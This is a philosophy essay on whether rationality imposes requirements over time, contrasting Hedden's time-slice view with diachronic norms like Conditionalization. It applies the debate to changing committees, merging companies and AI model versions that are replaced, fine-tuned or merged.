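# Do Groups and AI Model Versions Owe Consistency to Their Past? Diachronic and Time-Slice Views of Rationality

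## Rationality at a time and rationality over time

Philosophers of rationality ask what it takes for a person's beliefs, preferences and plans to make sense. Some of the requirements they propose apply at a single moment. For example, it is irrational to believe both that a shop is open and that it is closed, whatever one believed yesterday. Other proposed requirements apply over time, such as keeping one's attitudes consistent from one day to the next and not dropping them without a reason. Time-slice theorists deny that any basic requirement of rationality applies over time. The debate began with individual people, but it also applies to groups whose members change and to AI products whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

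*Time-slice rationality* (Hedden 2015) opens with two cases. In the first, a physicist called Fickle Frank keeps changing his mind about quantum mechanics without learning anything new. At breakfast he is fairly sure that the many-universes interpretation is correct. By mid-morning he favors the Copenhagen interpretation, at lunch the de Broglie-Bohm theory, and by afternoon tea he is convinced that some kind of hidden-variable approach must be right. The second case is a conference in Frankfurt, where a team from MIT, a professor from Cambridge and a philosopher of physics each defend a different interpretation, and at least a dozen interpretations have advocates in the hall.

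Frank's opinions over the day and the opinions in the hall are spread out in much the same way, yet only Frank seems irrational. The natural explanation is that his opinions all belong to one person, and that a person must coordinate with himself in a way that he need not coordinate with strangers. Hedden rejects this. In his view what separates the cases is evidence. Frank has the same evidence all day, while the physicists, if we fill in the story in the ordinary way, have read different papers and run different experiments. If they did share all their evidence, they too would have to agree. (Some philosophers doubt that Frank is irrational in the first place.)

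### Synchronic norms, diachronic norms and the time-slice view

A synchronic norm governs how attitudes fit together at one time, while a diachronic norm governs how attitudes at one time fit with attitudes at another. Time-slice theorists can accept many rules that sound diachronic, because anyone who breaks them also breaks a synchronic rule. The dispute is over rules that, as Doody (2019) puts it in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, a person can violate without violating any synchronic rule. In his example, you have a banana and pay a nickel to swap it for an apple, then pay another nickel to swap back. You end up with your banana and ten cents less. If you preferred the apple at the first swap and the banana at the second, it is hard to find a moment when you went wrong, yet the two trades together look foolish.

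Diachronic norms come in a stricter and a looser form, both of which Hedden rejects. Suppose that a board member resolves on Monday to vote for a merger. The stricter, "narrow-scope" form implies that she ought to vote for it on Tuesday because she resolved to, even if the resolution was stupid. The looser, "wide-scope" form implies only that she ought not to combine the resolution with a later vote against the merger, though neither need be wrong on its own. The difference matters to anyone who inherits a bad decision, because only the narrow-scope form implies that they ought to carry it out.

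His own view consists of two theses about time-slices. A time-slice is an agent at a single moment, with the attitudes and evidence it has then. According to Synchronicity, the attitudes you have at other times do not directly affect which ones you ought to have now. According to Impartiality, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role in determining which attitudes you ought to have as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

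The word "directly" in Synchronicity allows the past to have considerable indirect influence, so time-slice theorists do not require anyone to start afresh each day. Yesterday's reasoning leaves memories, notes and habits that are part of your state today. Doody contrasts two rules. "Follow through on the plans you made yesterday" is diachronic. "Follow through on the plans you currently believe you made yesterday" need not be, because it refers only to something in your mind now. The two rules nearly always recommend the same thing, but they differ when memory fails.

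Impartiality is easiest to see in a case where you clearly should defer to your later self. An envelope on your desk contains your blood test results, and you learn that, whatever they are, you will feel optimistic about your health once you have read them. It seems you should be optimistic already. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a general principle, Reflection, that you ought to adopt now the beliefs you expect to hold later. Hedden replies that you should trust your later self only because she will have seen more evidence and weighed it sensibly, which is also why you should trust a weather forecaster. That reason disappears if your later self will be drunk and sure that she can drive home, even though she will still be you.

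### Credences, Conditionalization and Uniqueness

Much of the debate uses numbers in place of plain belief. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The best-known diachronic norm for credences is Conditionalization. On learning E (and nothing more), your new credence in any claim H should equal your old credence in H given E:

P1(H) = P0(H | E)

where P0 is the set of credences before the news and P1 the set after it.

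An engineer wonders whether a bridge needs repair (H) and whether tomorrow's inspection will find rust (E). She gives credence 0.3 to rust and repair, 0.1 to rust without repair, 0.2 to repair without rust, and 0.4 to neither, so her credence that the bridge needs repair is 0.5. The inspector then finds rust. Conditionalization requires her to discard the two possibilities without rust and scale up the rest in proportion, which raises her credence in repair to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If she moves to 0.6 instead, she violates conditionalization, even though her credences obey the laws of probability both before the inspection and after it (0.6 for repair, 0.4 against). Conditionalization is a diachronic norm because the violation appears only when we compare her credences on the two days.

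Whether such a norm is needed depends on how many attitudes the evidence permits. Uniqueness is the claim that a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude to each proposition. Permissivism denies this and holds that the same evidence can allow more than one. If Uniqueness is true, Frank's case needs no diachronic norm, because his evidence supports only one attitude to the interpretations and he has held four, so he was irrational for most of the day. If permissivism is true, each of his opinions may have been permissible when he held it. Anyone who still thinks he was irrational must then add a rule against switching, such as Conditionalization, which lets a thinker start from any of the permitted credences but requires her to keep to that choice as evidence comes in.

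Hedden accepts Uniqueness and bases his replacement for Conditionalization on it. He holds that there is one rational "prior", a set of credences that reflects how plausible each claim is before any evidence, and that at each moment your credences should be that prior conditionalized on all the evidence you then have. This rule does not refer to your earlier beliefs. If your evidence only accumulates, though, the rule produces stability over time as a by-product, because it changes your credences just as ordinary Conditionalization would. Conditionalizing on a first batch of evidence and then on a second gives the same result as conditionalizing on both together.

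The weak point is the claim that there is a single rational prior. Hedden offers only what he calls preliminary considerations for it: a permissivist must regard her own opinions as an accident of where she started, and evidence cannot support both a claim and its opposite. But the philosopher Gideon Rosen has observed that a jury can split over a hard case without any juror being unreasonable. Hedden answers that jurors hear the same testimony but bring different memories and background knowledge, so their total evidence differs, and that falling short of the ideal is far from being crazy. He also allows that simplicity and explanatory power may conflict, with no correct way to weigh them. He thinks a rational person should then hold an imprecise opinion that spans all the weightings rather than pick one. This preserves Uniqueness but makes the one right attitude rather vague. For those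 who remain permissivists, he proposes a ban on being disposed at any given time to abandon one's current credences. He concedes that dispositions sometimes fail to show themselves, so the ban would allow some wild swings in credence.

Philosophers distinguish requirements of coherence, which concern how attitudes fit with one another, from requirements to respond to reasons, which concern how each attitude fits the evidence or whatever else counts in its favour. Hedden describes a trade-off between the two, which he illustrates partly with an argument of Niko Kolodny's. We may not need a separate rule against believing both H and not-H, since the evidence fails to support at least one of the two beliefs, and that is enough to make that belief a mistake. Preferences are different, because no evidence obliges you to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. If you prefer chocolate to vanilla,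 vanilla to strawberry and strawberry to chocolate, we cannot point to any one of those preferences as the mistake, so we need a rule of coherence to explain what is wrong with holding all three.

The trade-off suggests that a diachronic norm would be most needed for questions of taste, priorities or purpose. A time-slice theorist who accepts Uniqueness can explain why sensible people mostly keep the same views on questions of fact, but she cannot explain stable preferences in the same way. A reviewer of Hedden's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the problem with a student who wants to study medicine one day and journalism the next, and whose desires seem perfectly coherent on each day. Many decisions by committees and AI developers are of this kind, such as how to rank two worthy projects or how blunt an assistant's answers should be.

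### A committee and a product

Suppose a town planning committee has nine members, three of whom leave for good each year. After three years none of the original nine is left, but the committee still issues rulings under the same name, and officials treat the old rulings as its own. Philosophers use the term group agent for an organised group to which we can ascribe beliefs, preferences and actions over and above those of its members. The Frankfurt conference is not a group agent, because it has no views of its own about quantum mechanics, though its participants do. The planning committee is a much better candidate because it has a procedure for reaching positions, a record of them, and officials who act on them.

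Suppose the committee approves a house on a flood plain in its first year and, four years later, refuses an identical application on identical evidence. Someone who accepts diachronic norms has to decide whether one agent has changed its mind or two sets of people have disagreed, and the answer will depend on what makes successive memberships a single agent. The time-slice theorist can skip that question and ask whether the present committee's position fits its present evidence and its other present attitudes. The old ruling can still count, but only through the minutes, much as a person's past thinking reaches her through memory.

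The second application is an AI product that keeps its name while the developer changes the model behind it. A language model consists of weights, the very large collection of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. A model version, as the term is used here, is one fixed set of trained weights, released or used under a name. Some companies sell access to individual versions. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, part of the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, each identifier refers to one unchanging snapshot, and an updated version gets a new identifier. Behaviour can still shift a little, because the company may alter the systems around the weights, such as the safety classifiers or the software that samples the output.

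Model versions are less stable in consumer products. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, and existing conversations would "automatically continue" on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro. A user who returned to an unfinished GPT-5.1 conversation the next day therefore got replies from a different model, whose input included a transcript partly written by the old one. The notes also list changes made under the same model name. In May 2026 OpenAI updated the style of GPT-5.5 Instant, and in January it altered the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Changing the system prompt leaves the weights alone, so by the definition above the model version stays the same while its manner changes.

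Developers produce a successor model, a later version that replaces an earlier one in the same product line, in broadly two ways. In fine-tuning, they continue training the existing weights, usually on far less data than the original training, to adjust style, skills or safety behaviour. Much of what the earlier version learned carries over. In training anew, they start with fresh weights and repeat the whole process, beginning with pre-training, the long first stage that builds a model's general abilities from a very large body of data. Any resemblance to the old model then comes from shared data, shared methods, or the old model's outputs if the developer trains on them.

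Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and anything the provider does to it afterwards, including fine-tuning, belongs to the same model. One model can therefore include many versions. The Commission concedes that techniques such as merging the weights of several models make any boundary hard to draw. If someone other than the provider modifies a model, they take on a provider's duties only if the work uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. These rules determine who must file which documents. They do not bind the courts, and they leave open whether a fine-tuned successor is the same agent as its predecessor, or whether a language model has beliefs and preferences in the full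 sense.

### Three meanings of "owing"

The claim that a committee or a model version owes consistency to its past can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often switch between these meanings.

Owing consistency to one's past can mean that rationality requires it. On this reading, an agent that reverses itself for no reason is reasoning badly, even if nobody notices or suffers.

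It can also mean an obligation to people who relied on the earlier position. If a family bought land because the committee had approved similar houses, the committee may owe them notice, a grace period or compensation, even when new flood data make the reversal entirely rational. Companies may have similar obligations when they withdraw models. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users called the change "painful" and the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists "costs to users who value particular models" among the drawbacks of retirement, and the company has committed to preserving the weights of retired models. Whatever is owed in these cases, it is most naturally owed by the company, which made the offer people relied on. The company could meet that obligation by keeping the old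 version available, without making the new one agree with it.

Lastly, consistency may be merely a useful policy. A committee might refuse to reopen any decision for two years because rehearing old cases takes too much time. Anthropic has advised developers to build finished applications on a specific dated version of a model, rather than an alias that moves to the newest one, so that behaviour stays predictable. Such a policy is worth keeping as long as it is useful. Part of the ordinary case against Frank is also practical, since a man who changes his theory three times a day will get little physics done.

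We can tell the three apart in a given case by setting two of them aside. Suppose that nobody relied on the committee's old ruling and that being inconsistent does the committee no harm. If the unexplained reversal is still a mistake, it must be a mistake of rationality. The main question is whether any mistake remains in such cases, for the committee and the model version as much as for Frank.

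## Thought experiments about copying, splitting and forgetting

The planning committee's reversal is hard to judge because members leave and files go missing between the two rulings, and it becomes unclear whether the same committee is still sitting. Philosophers use imaginary cases to separate these changes. In some, we know what evidence everyone has but cannot say which later person, if any, is the same as the earlier one. In others, the person plainly stays the same but loses evidence. Hedden uses both kinds to argue for the time-slice view.

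### Pre, Lefty and Righty

A woman called Pre enters a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans her body, vaporizes it and at the same moment produces two molecule-for-molecule duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Both have all of Pre's memories and opinions. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre becomes Lefty, Righty, both or neither.

Give Pre the credences of the bridge engineer. She was 0.5 confident that the bridge needs repair, and 0.75 confident on the supposition that the inspection finds rust. Lefty steps out in Los Angeles and reads that it did. From this kind of case Hedden argues as follows:

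1. Once we know what evidence Lefty has, we can work out how confident she ought to be about the bridge. We do not first have to decide whether she is Pre.
2. Conditionalization links a person's new credences to that same person's old ones. If Lefty is Pre, it requires her to move to 0.75. If she is someone else, it is as if she had just come into existence, and Pre's credences do not constrain her.
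3. So if Conditionalization were a basic requirement, we would have to decide whether Lefty is Pre before we could say what she ought to believe.
4. Since we do not have to decide that, Conditionalization is not a basic requirement, and neither is any other rule that refers to personal identity over time.

Lefty will in fact emerge with Pre's credences, but the argument is about whether those credences ought to constrain her. Hedden accepts that facts about identity can be ordinary evidence. If what seem to be two people tell you that a shop has closed, and you then learn that they were the same person, the second report is weaker evidence. He thinks this is because the reports have a common source, since you should discount Bob's report in the same way if he heard the news from Alice, who also told you.

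The argument depends mostly on its first step. That step is very plausible if the evidence settles how confident Lefty should be, as Uniqueness implies. Suppose instead that the evidence permits any confidence from 0.6 to 0.75. Lefty steps out at 0.75 and an hour later, having learned nothing more, drops to 0.6. People who think Fickle Frank is irrational will probably think the same of Lefty, without needing to know whether she is Pre. They would agree with Hedden that identity is irrelevant but still hold that Lefty's history matters. They need some other link between Lefty and Pre that holds whichever theory of personal identity is true.

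### Psychological continuity in place of identity

The obvious candidate to replace personal identity is psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits that connects a person at one time with a person at another. Derek Parfit, who made cases like Pre's famous, thought that continuity with the right sort of cause was what mattered, not identity. Lefty and Righty are both continuous with Pre, so we could rewrite Conditionalization to tie your credences to those of any earlier time-slice with which you are continuous. Hedden finds this sort of suggestion in Christopher Meacham's work.

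Hedden's first objection is technical. Continuity comes in degrees, so a woman of eighty may be only weakly continuous with herself at twenty. Presumably her old credences should then constrain her only weakly, but it is hard to turn this into a formula. We could not take a weighted average, because if the evidence permits a range of credences, there is no single number to average with the old one. A cut-off, above which the old credences bind fully and below which they do not bind, would be arbitrary. He admits he has no proof that a good formula is impossible.

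The other, deeper objection is that mere continuity with a past thinker doesn't explain why her credences should constrain yours. What you ought to believe depends on what bears on the truth, and continuity with Pre is no more evidence about a bridge than identity with Pre would be. A defender of continuity could reply that it matters for a different reason, because a thinker who cannot build on her earlier conclusions will never finish a long piece of reasoning. But that reply appeals to the needs of reasoning, and the duplication case doesn't support it.

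Unlike identity, continuity can also branch. Fission, as in Pre's case, does little harm to the rewritten rule, since Lefty and Righty each have only one predecessor. Fusion, in which two people combine into one, is a bigger problem. If the two had different credences, the rule would require the resulting person to match both. Hedden mentions this problem in a footnote but does not rest his case on it, because he finds it unclear which of the two people's beliefs and desires the resulting person would have and how the surgery could work.

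### Two Roads to Shangri-La

Hedden's other argument starts from internalism, roughly the view that being rational means thinking sensibly given your own perspective. He says your perspective consists of your present mental states. Internalists already accept that hidden facts about the outside world, such as whether your eyes are reliable, make no difference to what you ought to believe unless they affect your mind. Hedden argues that the same should hold for hidden facts about your past.

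The philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a case that tests this. Two paths lead to Shangri-La, one by the mountains and one by the sea, and the guardians toss a fair coin to decide which you will take. If you go by the mountains, your memory stays intact. If you go by the sea, the guardians will replace your memory of the sea with a false memory of the mountains as you enter the city. You know all this in advance. The coin sends you by the mountains. How confident should you be, at each stage, that your route is the mountain path?

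| Stage | What your evidence seems to support | What Conditionalization requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On the mountain path | 1 | 1 |
| Inside Shangri-La | 0.5 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the last row. Inside the city you seem to remember mountains, but you would seem to remember them whichever route you had taken, so your only useful evidence about your route is that the coin was fair. Conditionalization, however, changes your credences only when you learn something, and you learn nothing new about your route when you enter the city, so it requires you to remain certain of it.

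The same thing happens in ordinary forgetting. You are certain this morning that you had cereal for breakfast. In ten years you will have forgotten, without having learned anything that counts against it. Conditionalization requires you to stay certain about the cereal, which Hedden calls crazy. If we say that the rule does not apply to forgetting, then it is not a complete account of rational belief change, and we still need a rule for the cases it leaves out.

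One diachronist reply draws on Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge is a mental state. On this view, a traveller who came by the mountains may know that she did, while one who came by the sea only seems to remember doing so. Their mental states then differ, so even an internalist could allow the mountain traveller to stay certain. Hedden is willing to count knowledge as a mental state, but he argues that the traveller loses this knowledge at the gate, because the coin could easily have landed the other way and left her with the same belief when it was false. Even if she keeps the knowledge, he thinks other examples of lost knowledge will make his point.

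Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, rejects the idea that evidence consists only of how things are with you now. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, though he remembers neither the game nor how he heard the result. In his view, the fact itself became part of his evidence in 2005 and has remained so, and he does not have to infer it from how his memory now seems. He points out that the usual verdict on Shangri-La assumes that the traveller's evidence consists of her apparent memories. Otherwise it would not matter that she would have the same apparent memory whichever route she took.

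To illustrate this, he imagines a traveller called Hugh, who takes the mountain path with a camera in his glasses while Laurie watches on a distant screen. The guardians tamper with nobody's memory. That night the two men appear to have the same evidence, yet many people think Laurie can reasonably be sure of Hugh's route and Hugh can't. An internalist can explain the difference by saying that Hugh's evidence is that he seems to remember mountains, while Laurie's is that he seems to remember seeing them on the screen, and both know that only Hugh's memory was at risk. But this explanation commits the internalist to the claim that we always work out the past from how it now seems to us, which is much less obvious than the verdict on Shangri-La.

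Another option is to keep a diachronic norm but repair it. Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, replaces Conditionalization with Generalized Conditionalization, which covers losing information as well as gaining it. He later developed the approach in the book *Quitting Certainties*. Roughly, if you have fewer certainties than before, your credences should be those you would get by conditionalizing your starting credences on the certainties that remain. Inside Shangri-La you are no longer certain of your route, so you go back to 0.5. The rule is still diachronic because it requires your credences at different times to fit the same starting credences.

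If Uniqueness is true, only one starting point is rational and Titelbaum's rule gives essentially the same results as Hedden's. The two rules differ only if the evidence allows several starting points, because Titelbaum's rule then forbids you to switch from one to another. Shangri-La is a good objection to strict Conditionalization, but it does not help us choose between the two rules, because a diachronist can accept it and remain a diachronist.

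### Replacing Conditionalization

Under Hedden's replacement rule, Synchronic Conditionalization, your credences should be the one rational prior conditionalized on your present total evidence. The rule treats learning and forgetting alike, because it doesn't matter whether your evidence has grown or shrunk since yesterday. It also applies to Lefty and Righty without any theory of personal identity.

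Meacham proposed a different replacement rule for internalists who do not want to assume a single rational prior. It sets your new credences using your present beliefs about what your previous credences were. Suppose the bridge engineer learns that the inspector found rust, but has forgotten how confident she used to be that rust would mean repair. She is 70% sure the figure was 0.8 and 30% sure it was 0.4. Meacham's rule gives her a new credence in repair of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68.

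Cassell, in *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians*, grants the case for the time-slice view and asks whether these rules can replace Conditionalization. Meacham's rule gives no guidance when someone has no opinion about her earlier credences, which must be most of the time. Even when she has one, the rule matches Conditionalization only if that opinion is certain and correct. If the engineer is certain that the old figure was 0.8 when it was 0.4, Meacham's rule gives 0.8 and Conditionalization gives 0.4. Cassell concludes that the two rules are less closely related than they look. This may not trouble an internalist, who wanted a rule that depends on how things look to the engineer now.

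The objection to Hedden's rule concerns conflicting evidence. On Monday it seems to a birdwatcher that a bird is blue. On Tuesday it seems to her that the bird is not blue, and she still remembers Monday. If her total evidence includes both that the bird is blue and that it is not, her evidence is contradictory, and no one can conditionalize on a contradiction. She could avoid this by counting only true propositions as evidence, or by taking her evidence to be that the bird seemed blue on Monday and seemed not to be blue on Tuesday. Cassell rejects both solutions because Hedden presents his rule as neutral between theories of evidence, and either solution would give up that neutrality.

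Cassell's own rule keeps Hedden's single prior and adds the thinker's present view of how reliable each seeming was. If the birdwatcher is three times as confident in the process behind Monday's seeming as in the one behind Tuesday's, she has credence 0.75 in blue and 0.25 in not blue. Her credence in any further claim A is then 0.75 × P(A | blue) + 0.25 × P(A | not blue). If she has no view about which seeming was more reliable, she weights them equally.

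Organisations seem to lose little by avoiding the conflict. A planning office may hold two surveys of the same field, one reporting flooding and the other none. Sensible officials record that one surveyor reported flooding in March and another reported dry ground in August, rather than entering "it floods" and "it does not flood" as two facts. They then ask whom to trust. Most of an organisation's evidence already comes with an author and a date.

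### Reflection and deference to experts

Reflection, van Fraassen's principle about your future beliefs, also has a precise form. If P0 is your present set of credences and P1 the set you will have later, it requires that

P0(H | P1(H) = n) = n

Under Reflection, for example, you should now be 0.9 confident in H on the supposition that you will later be 0.9 confident in H. Reflection is a synchronic norm because it concerns your present beliefs about your later credences, whatever those turn out to be. So the dispute over it bears on Impartiality, the thesis that your own other stages have no special standing, and not on Synchronicity.

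Besides the drunk who will feel sure that she can drive, the main counterexample to Reflection is forgetting what you had for breakfast. With the bowl in front of you, you can predict that in ten years you will be quite unsure what you ate today, so Reflection would require you to be unsure now. Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument, but *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) contends that the argument works only if the bookie has infallible access to your credences.

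The usual repair to Reflection adds an exception for cases in which you expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence. Hedden thinks the repaired principle is true but too narrow. It covers only deference to future selves, but if you believe in ten years that you were once sure about the cereal, you should defer to your earlier self. And if someone tells Pre what Lefty and Righty will think about quantum mechanics, she can decide whether to trust them without first deciding whether she will survive as either.

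He therefore proposes Expert Deference. An expert is anyone you believe has strictly more evidence than you and evaluates it rationally. Supposing that an expert has credence n in H, your own credence in H should be n. Your later self often counts as an expert, and so does the weather forecaster.

Suppose two experts disagree about whether it will rain. Alice puts the chance at 0.5 and Bob puts it at 0.75, so you cannot match both. Hedden replies that you could not rationally be certain that both are experts and that these are their credences. If you were, both would know everything you know, including each other's credences, and each would know that the other knew, and so on. By a theorem of Robert Aumann's, people who start from the same prior and have this kind of common knowledge must agree. The reply assumes Uniqueness, which guarantees that Alice and Bob start from the same prior.

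Expert Deference follows from the laws of probability if you and the expert share a prior, you know what that prior is, and the bodies of evidence she might have are mutually exclusive. You can then work back from her credence of n in H to the bodies of evidence that would have produced it. Each of them supports H to degree n, so learning that she has one of them also supports H to degree n.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. In an example that Hedden takes from Williamson, restated here in terms of boxes, a ring is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. If it is in box 1, you will learn that box 2 is empty. If it is in box 2, you will learn that box 1 is empty. If it is in box 3, you will learn that both of the others are empty. Your introspection is imperfect, so when you learn that one box is empty, you cannot rule out that you have also learned that the other is. Your later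 credence that the ring is in box 1 or 2 will therefore be 1/2 if it is in either of them, and 0 if it is in box 3. So if you now suppose that your later credence will be 1/2, you should be certain that the ring is in box 1 or 2, but Reflection and Expert Deference both require a credence of 1/2. Hedden concludes that either both principles hold or neither does, so whatever is right about deferring to your later self is an instance of deferring to anyone better informed.

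### Companies that split and merge

Companies, unlike people, do divide and fuse. Suppose a drug company splits in two and each half takes a complete copy of its research archive, much like Lefty and Righty. Lawyers will decide which half keeps the old name and which gets the lease. But nobody would use their decision to work out how confident either half should be that a certain compound is toxic, since both halves can check the archive. This realistic case gives some support to the first step of Hedden's argument.

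The argument from copying is strongest on questions of fact, but the parent company will also have had priorities. If it ranked research on rare diseases above research on common ones, its evidence may not have required that ranking, and neither half can learn from the archive whether to keep it. The split gives us no reason to think that the halves must keep the ranking, but it also doesn't show that they could rationally drop it overnight for no reason.

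Mergers are closer to the case that Hedden set aside. Companies A and B have each run an independent trial of the same compound. A began with credence 0.5 that the compound works, and B, more pessimistic about compounds of this type, began with 0.2. Each trial's result was four times as likely if the compound works as if it does not, which raised A's credence to 0.8 and B's to 0.5. The companies then merge and pool their trial records.

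If we treat A as the surviving company, Conditionalization requires it to start from 0.8 and add B's trial, which gives 16/17, or about 0.94. If we treat B as the survivor, it starts from 0.5 and adds A's trial, which gives 0.8. If the merger has created a new company, Conditionalization does not tie it to either history. So the credence the merged company ought to have, and perhaps its decision to go ahead with the drug, would depend on which company took over the other. A continuity-based rule does no better, because the merged company is continuous with both.

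The merger also avoids what Hedden found obscure about fusion, because contracts and archives show what each company brought. But it only partly supplies the missing case, because the trouble arises from the companies' different priors. If both had started at 0.5, it would not matter which one survived. On Hedden's view, at most one of the two priors was rational, and the merged company should apply the right one to both trials. A permissivist who accepts the time-slice view must allow both 0.94 and 0.8, so she has no single answer to give the board. Her advantage is that her verdict does not depend on which company bought the other. A diachronist could also say that a merger makes a new group agent, which should combine the old credences by a pooling rule. That would be a new norm and would need its own defence.

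### Copied and merged weights

A developer can copy a model's weights exactly, and the original survives, unlike Pre. Suppose a company makes two copies and fine-tunes one to draft legal letters and the other to tutor children. Asking which copy is "really" the old model seems pointless here, since the old model is still on the disk.

The time-slice theorist would judge each copy by the information it has, but it is hard to say what information a language model has. Hedden's rule requires separating the prior from the evidence. We can do this roughly in Lefty's case, because we know what she has seen and read. Training leaves a model with one set of numbers, in which facts absorbed from data are mixed with habits of response. If the tutor becomes more hesitant about medical questions after fine-tuning, the new data may have contained grounds for doubt, which would count as evidence, or the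 developer may have rewarded caution, which would not. So the theorist still has to decide whether the two copies have the same evidence, even though she can avoid asking whether they are the same agent.

Developers also merge models, most simply by averaging the weights of two versions fine-tuned from the same ancestor. This is a real case of fusion with a precise procedure, but the procedure does not answer Hedden's question about which beliefs go into the result. Averaging two models' weights does not generally average their answers, so if one version treats a claim as likely and the other treats it as doubtful, developers have to test the merged model to see how it treats the claim.

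The company merger is therefore the better test case, because someone can read its two archives together and ask what they jointly support, whereas averaged model weights do not come with a list of each parent model's reasons.

### Staff who leave and conversations that disappear

Over the years a bridge inspector notices that a bridge sways in a west wind. She tells her colleagues but never writes it down, and the department becomes 0.9 confident that the bridge needs repair. Ten years later she and everyone she told have left. Conditionalization would require the department to stay at 0.9, since it has learned nothing to the contrary, but nobody there would know the figure or could give a reason for it. Whether her knowledge was ever the department's evidence depends on how one defines a group's evidence.

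Hedden distinguishes what is irrational from what is merely worse than it might have been. Forgetting leaves you worse informed, as does never having found out, but neither makes your present beliefs irrational. By this standard, the department was careless not to write the observation down, but its present staff are not irrational.

The case changes if a ledger preserves the figure but not the reasons for it. Under Expert Deference, new staff should adopt 0.9 if they think the old team knew more than they do and judged its evidence sensibly. An office can therefore keep a conclusion after losing the grounds for it, without any diachronic norm requiring it to. If the new staff also have a recent survey that the old team never saw, neither team has strictly more evidence. Expert Deference then does not apply, and the staff have to weigh the ledger against the survey.

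Hedden considers someone who forgets the evidence against a claim because her racial bias makes her want the claim to be true. If the bias later disappears, he says, neither she nor her belief need be irrational, though she was irrational while she had the bias. He compares this to a bias that keeps someone away from the conferences and bookshops where she would have found the evidence. But it is irrational for her to ignore evidence she still has.

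This verdict is uncomfortable when applied to a company. Suppose managers shred a product's unfavourable safety tests and then retire. Their successors, who suspect nothing and find only favourable results, may rationally believe that the product is safe. A diachronist will feel that something is wrong with the company's belief as well as its conduct. The time-slice theorist can reply that the managers did wrong, that the company may owe compensation to anyone who gets hurt, and that the successors' belief becomes irrational if they learn about the shredding and do not allow for it. This reply seems to me to explain most of the discomfort, though perhaps not all.

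Language models lose evidence in this way all the time. A conversation usually leaves the weights unchanged, so even the same model version begins each new conversation without the earlier ones, unless the product supplies them as text. Replacing the version only makes the loss more noticeable. If a user told GPT-5.1 about a penicillin allergy, and its replacement has no access to that conversation, the replacement makes no reasoning error by asking about allergies again. Whether the company should have passed the information on is a question about what it owes its users.

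When the transcript does carry over, the successor is in much the same position as staff with a ledger. It may lack a file that its predecessor read, but its training included more recent data, so again neither has strictly more evidence. It also faces a mild version of Shangri-La. Software developers who call a model through a programming interface commonly send the whole transcript with each request and can edit the earlier replies, so the successor cannot tell from the text alone whether its predecessor wrote them. How much it should trust the transcript depends on how often people alter such text, much as the traveller's 0.5 depended on the fairness of the coin.

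Weatherson's defence of memory does not extend to testimony. He thinks that memory can keep a fact in your evidence, but that when someone else tells you something, the evidence you get in the first instance is that she said it. On his view, it matters whether the committee's minutes are its own memory or testimony from earlier people, and whether a transcript is the model's past or a stranger's. Hedden's rule treats memory and testimony alike. If Weatherson is right, we must know whether a successor is the same agent as its predecessor before we can say what it ought to believe.

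## Arguments from fickleness, reasoning and plans

The copying cases do not explain why most people will think that Lefty goes wrong if she switches from one permitted confidence to another without learning anything, or why they think the same of Fickle Frank. A time-slice theorist must either say what the mistake is without appealing to a rule against switching, or explain why we imagine there is one.

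### What Frank gets wrong

A time-slice theorist who accepts Uniqueness can say that most of Frank's stages misjudged the evidence. This explanation faults the individual stages and not the switching. Suppose the evidence favours the Copenhagen interpretation, which Frank accepts from mid-morning until lunch. His colleague Stella has the same evidence and believes in many universes all day. On this view Stella is irrational all day, while Frank is rational for a couple of hours, so he does slightly better than she does. A time-slice theorist can accept this odd result and add that Stella's steadiness has a practical benefit, since it lets her get some physics done. But people who call Frank irrational seem to be objecting to the switching itself.

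If the evidence leaves the interpretations roughly balanced, Hedden recommends an imprecise opinion, which he compares to a committee in your head whose members each have their own credences. Anyone who settles on one member's opinion goes beyond the evidence, so Frank's and Stella's opinions would all be mistakes.

Without Uniqueness, the explanation fails, because each of Frank's opinions may have been permissible. Permissivists need not say this about every question because, as *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* points out, Uniqueness is a universal claim that a single permissive case would refute. Defenders of Uniqueness therefore have to explain away every apparent case, by arguing that the two sides have different evidence, that the evidence supports an imprecise attitude covering both opinions, or that somebody has made a mistake.

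Permissivism has difficulties of its own. Roger White has asked why, if the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, you should not take a pill that gives you one of them at random. The usual reply is that a thinker has standards, such as how much weight she gives to simplicity, and regards them as a better guide to the truth than the alternatives. The pill might leave her with a belief that her own standards reject. But on this reply, Frank has no reason to change his belief while his standards and evidence stay the same. To keep changing his mind, he would have to change his standards several times a day, which returns us to the original question of whether doing so is a mistake.

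Ginger Schultheis objects that permissivism allows credences that are clearly worse than others. Suppose you know that credences in the middle of a range are rational, but not exactly where the rational range ends. Choosing a credence near the edge then looks like a needless risk, because it might be irrational and one in the middle certainly isn't. Bradley (2021), in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, argues that permissivists can block this objection, and that the issue depends on whether we should be certain that our credences are rational.

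Defenders of Uniqueness, in turn, have difficulty saying what could single out one rational prior. Hedden concedes that every attempt to identify it with a short list of formal principles has failed. He thinks the constraints are substantive, such as a preference for simpler or more explanatory hypotheses. He also thinks moderate permissivists need such constraints, if only to rule out someone who expects the future to be unlike the past. That is a fair point, but excluding the crazy priors is much easier than excluding all but one. Uniqueness seems most plausible for questions like the bridge inspection, where there are records of similar bridges, and least plausible for questions like Frank's.

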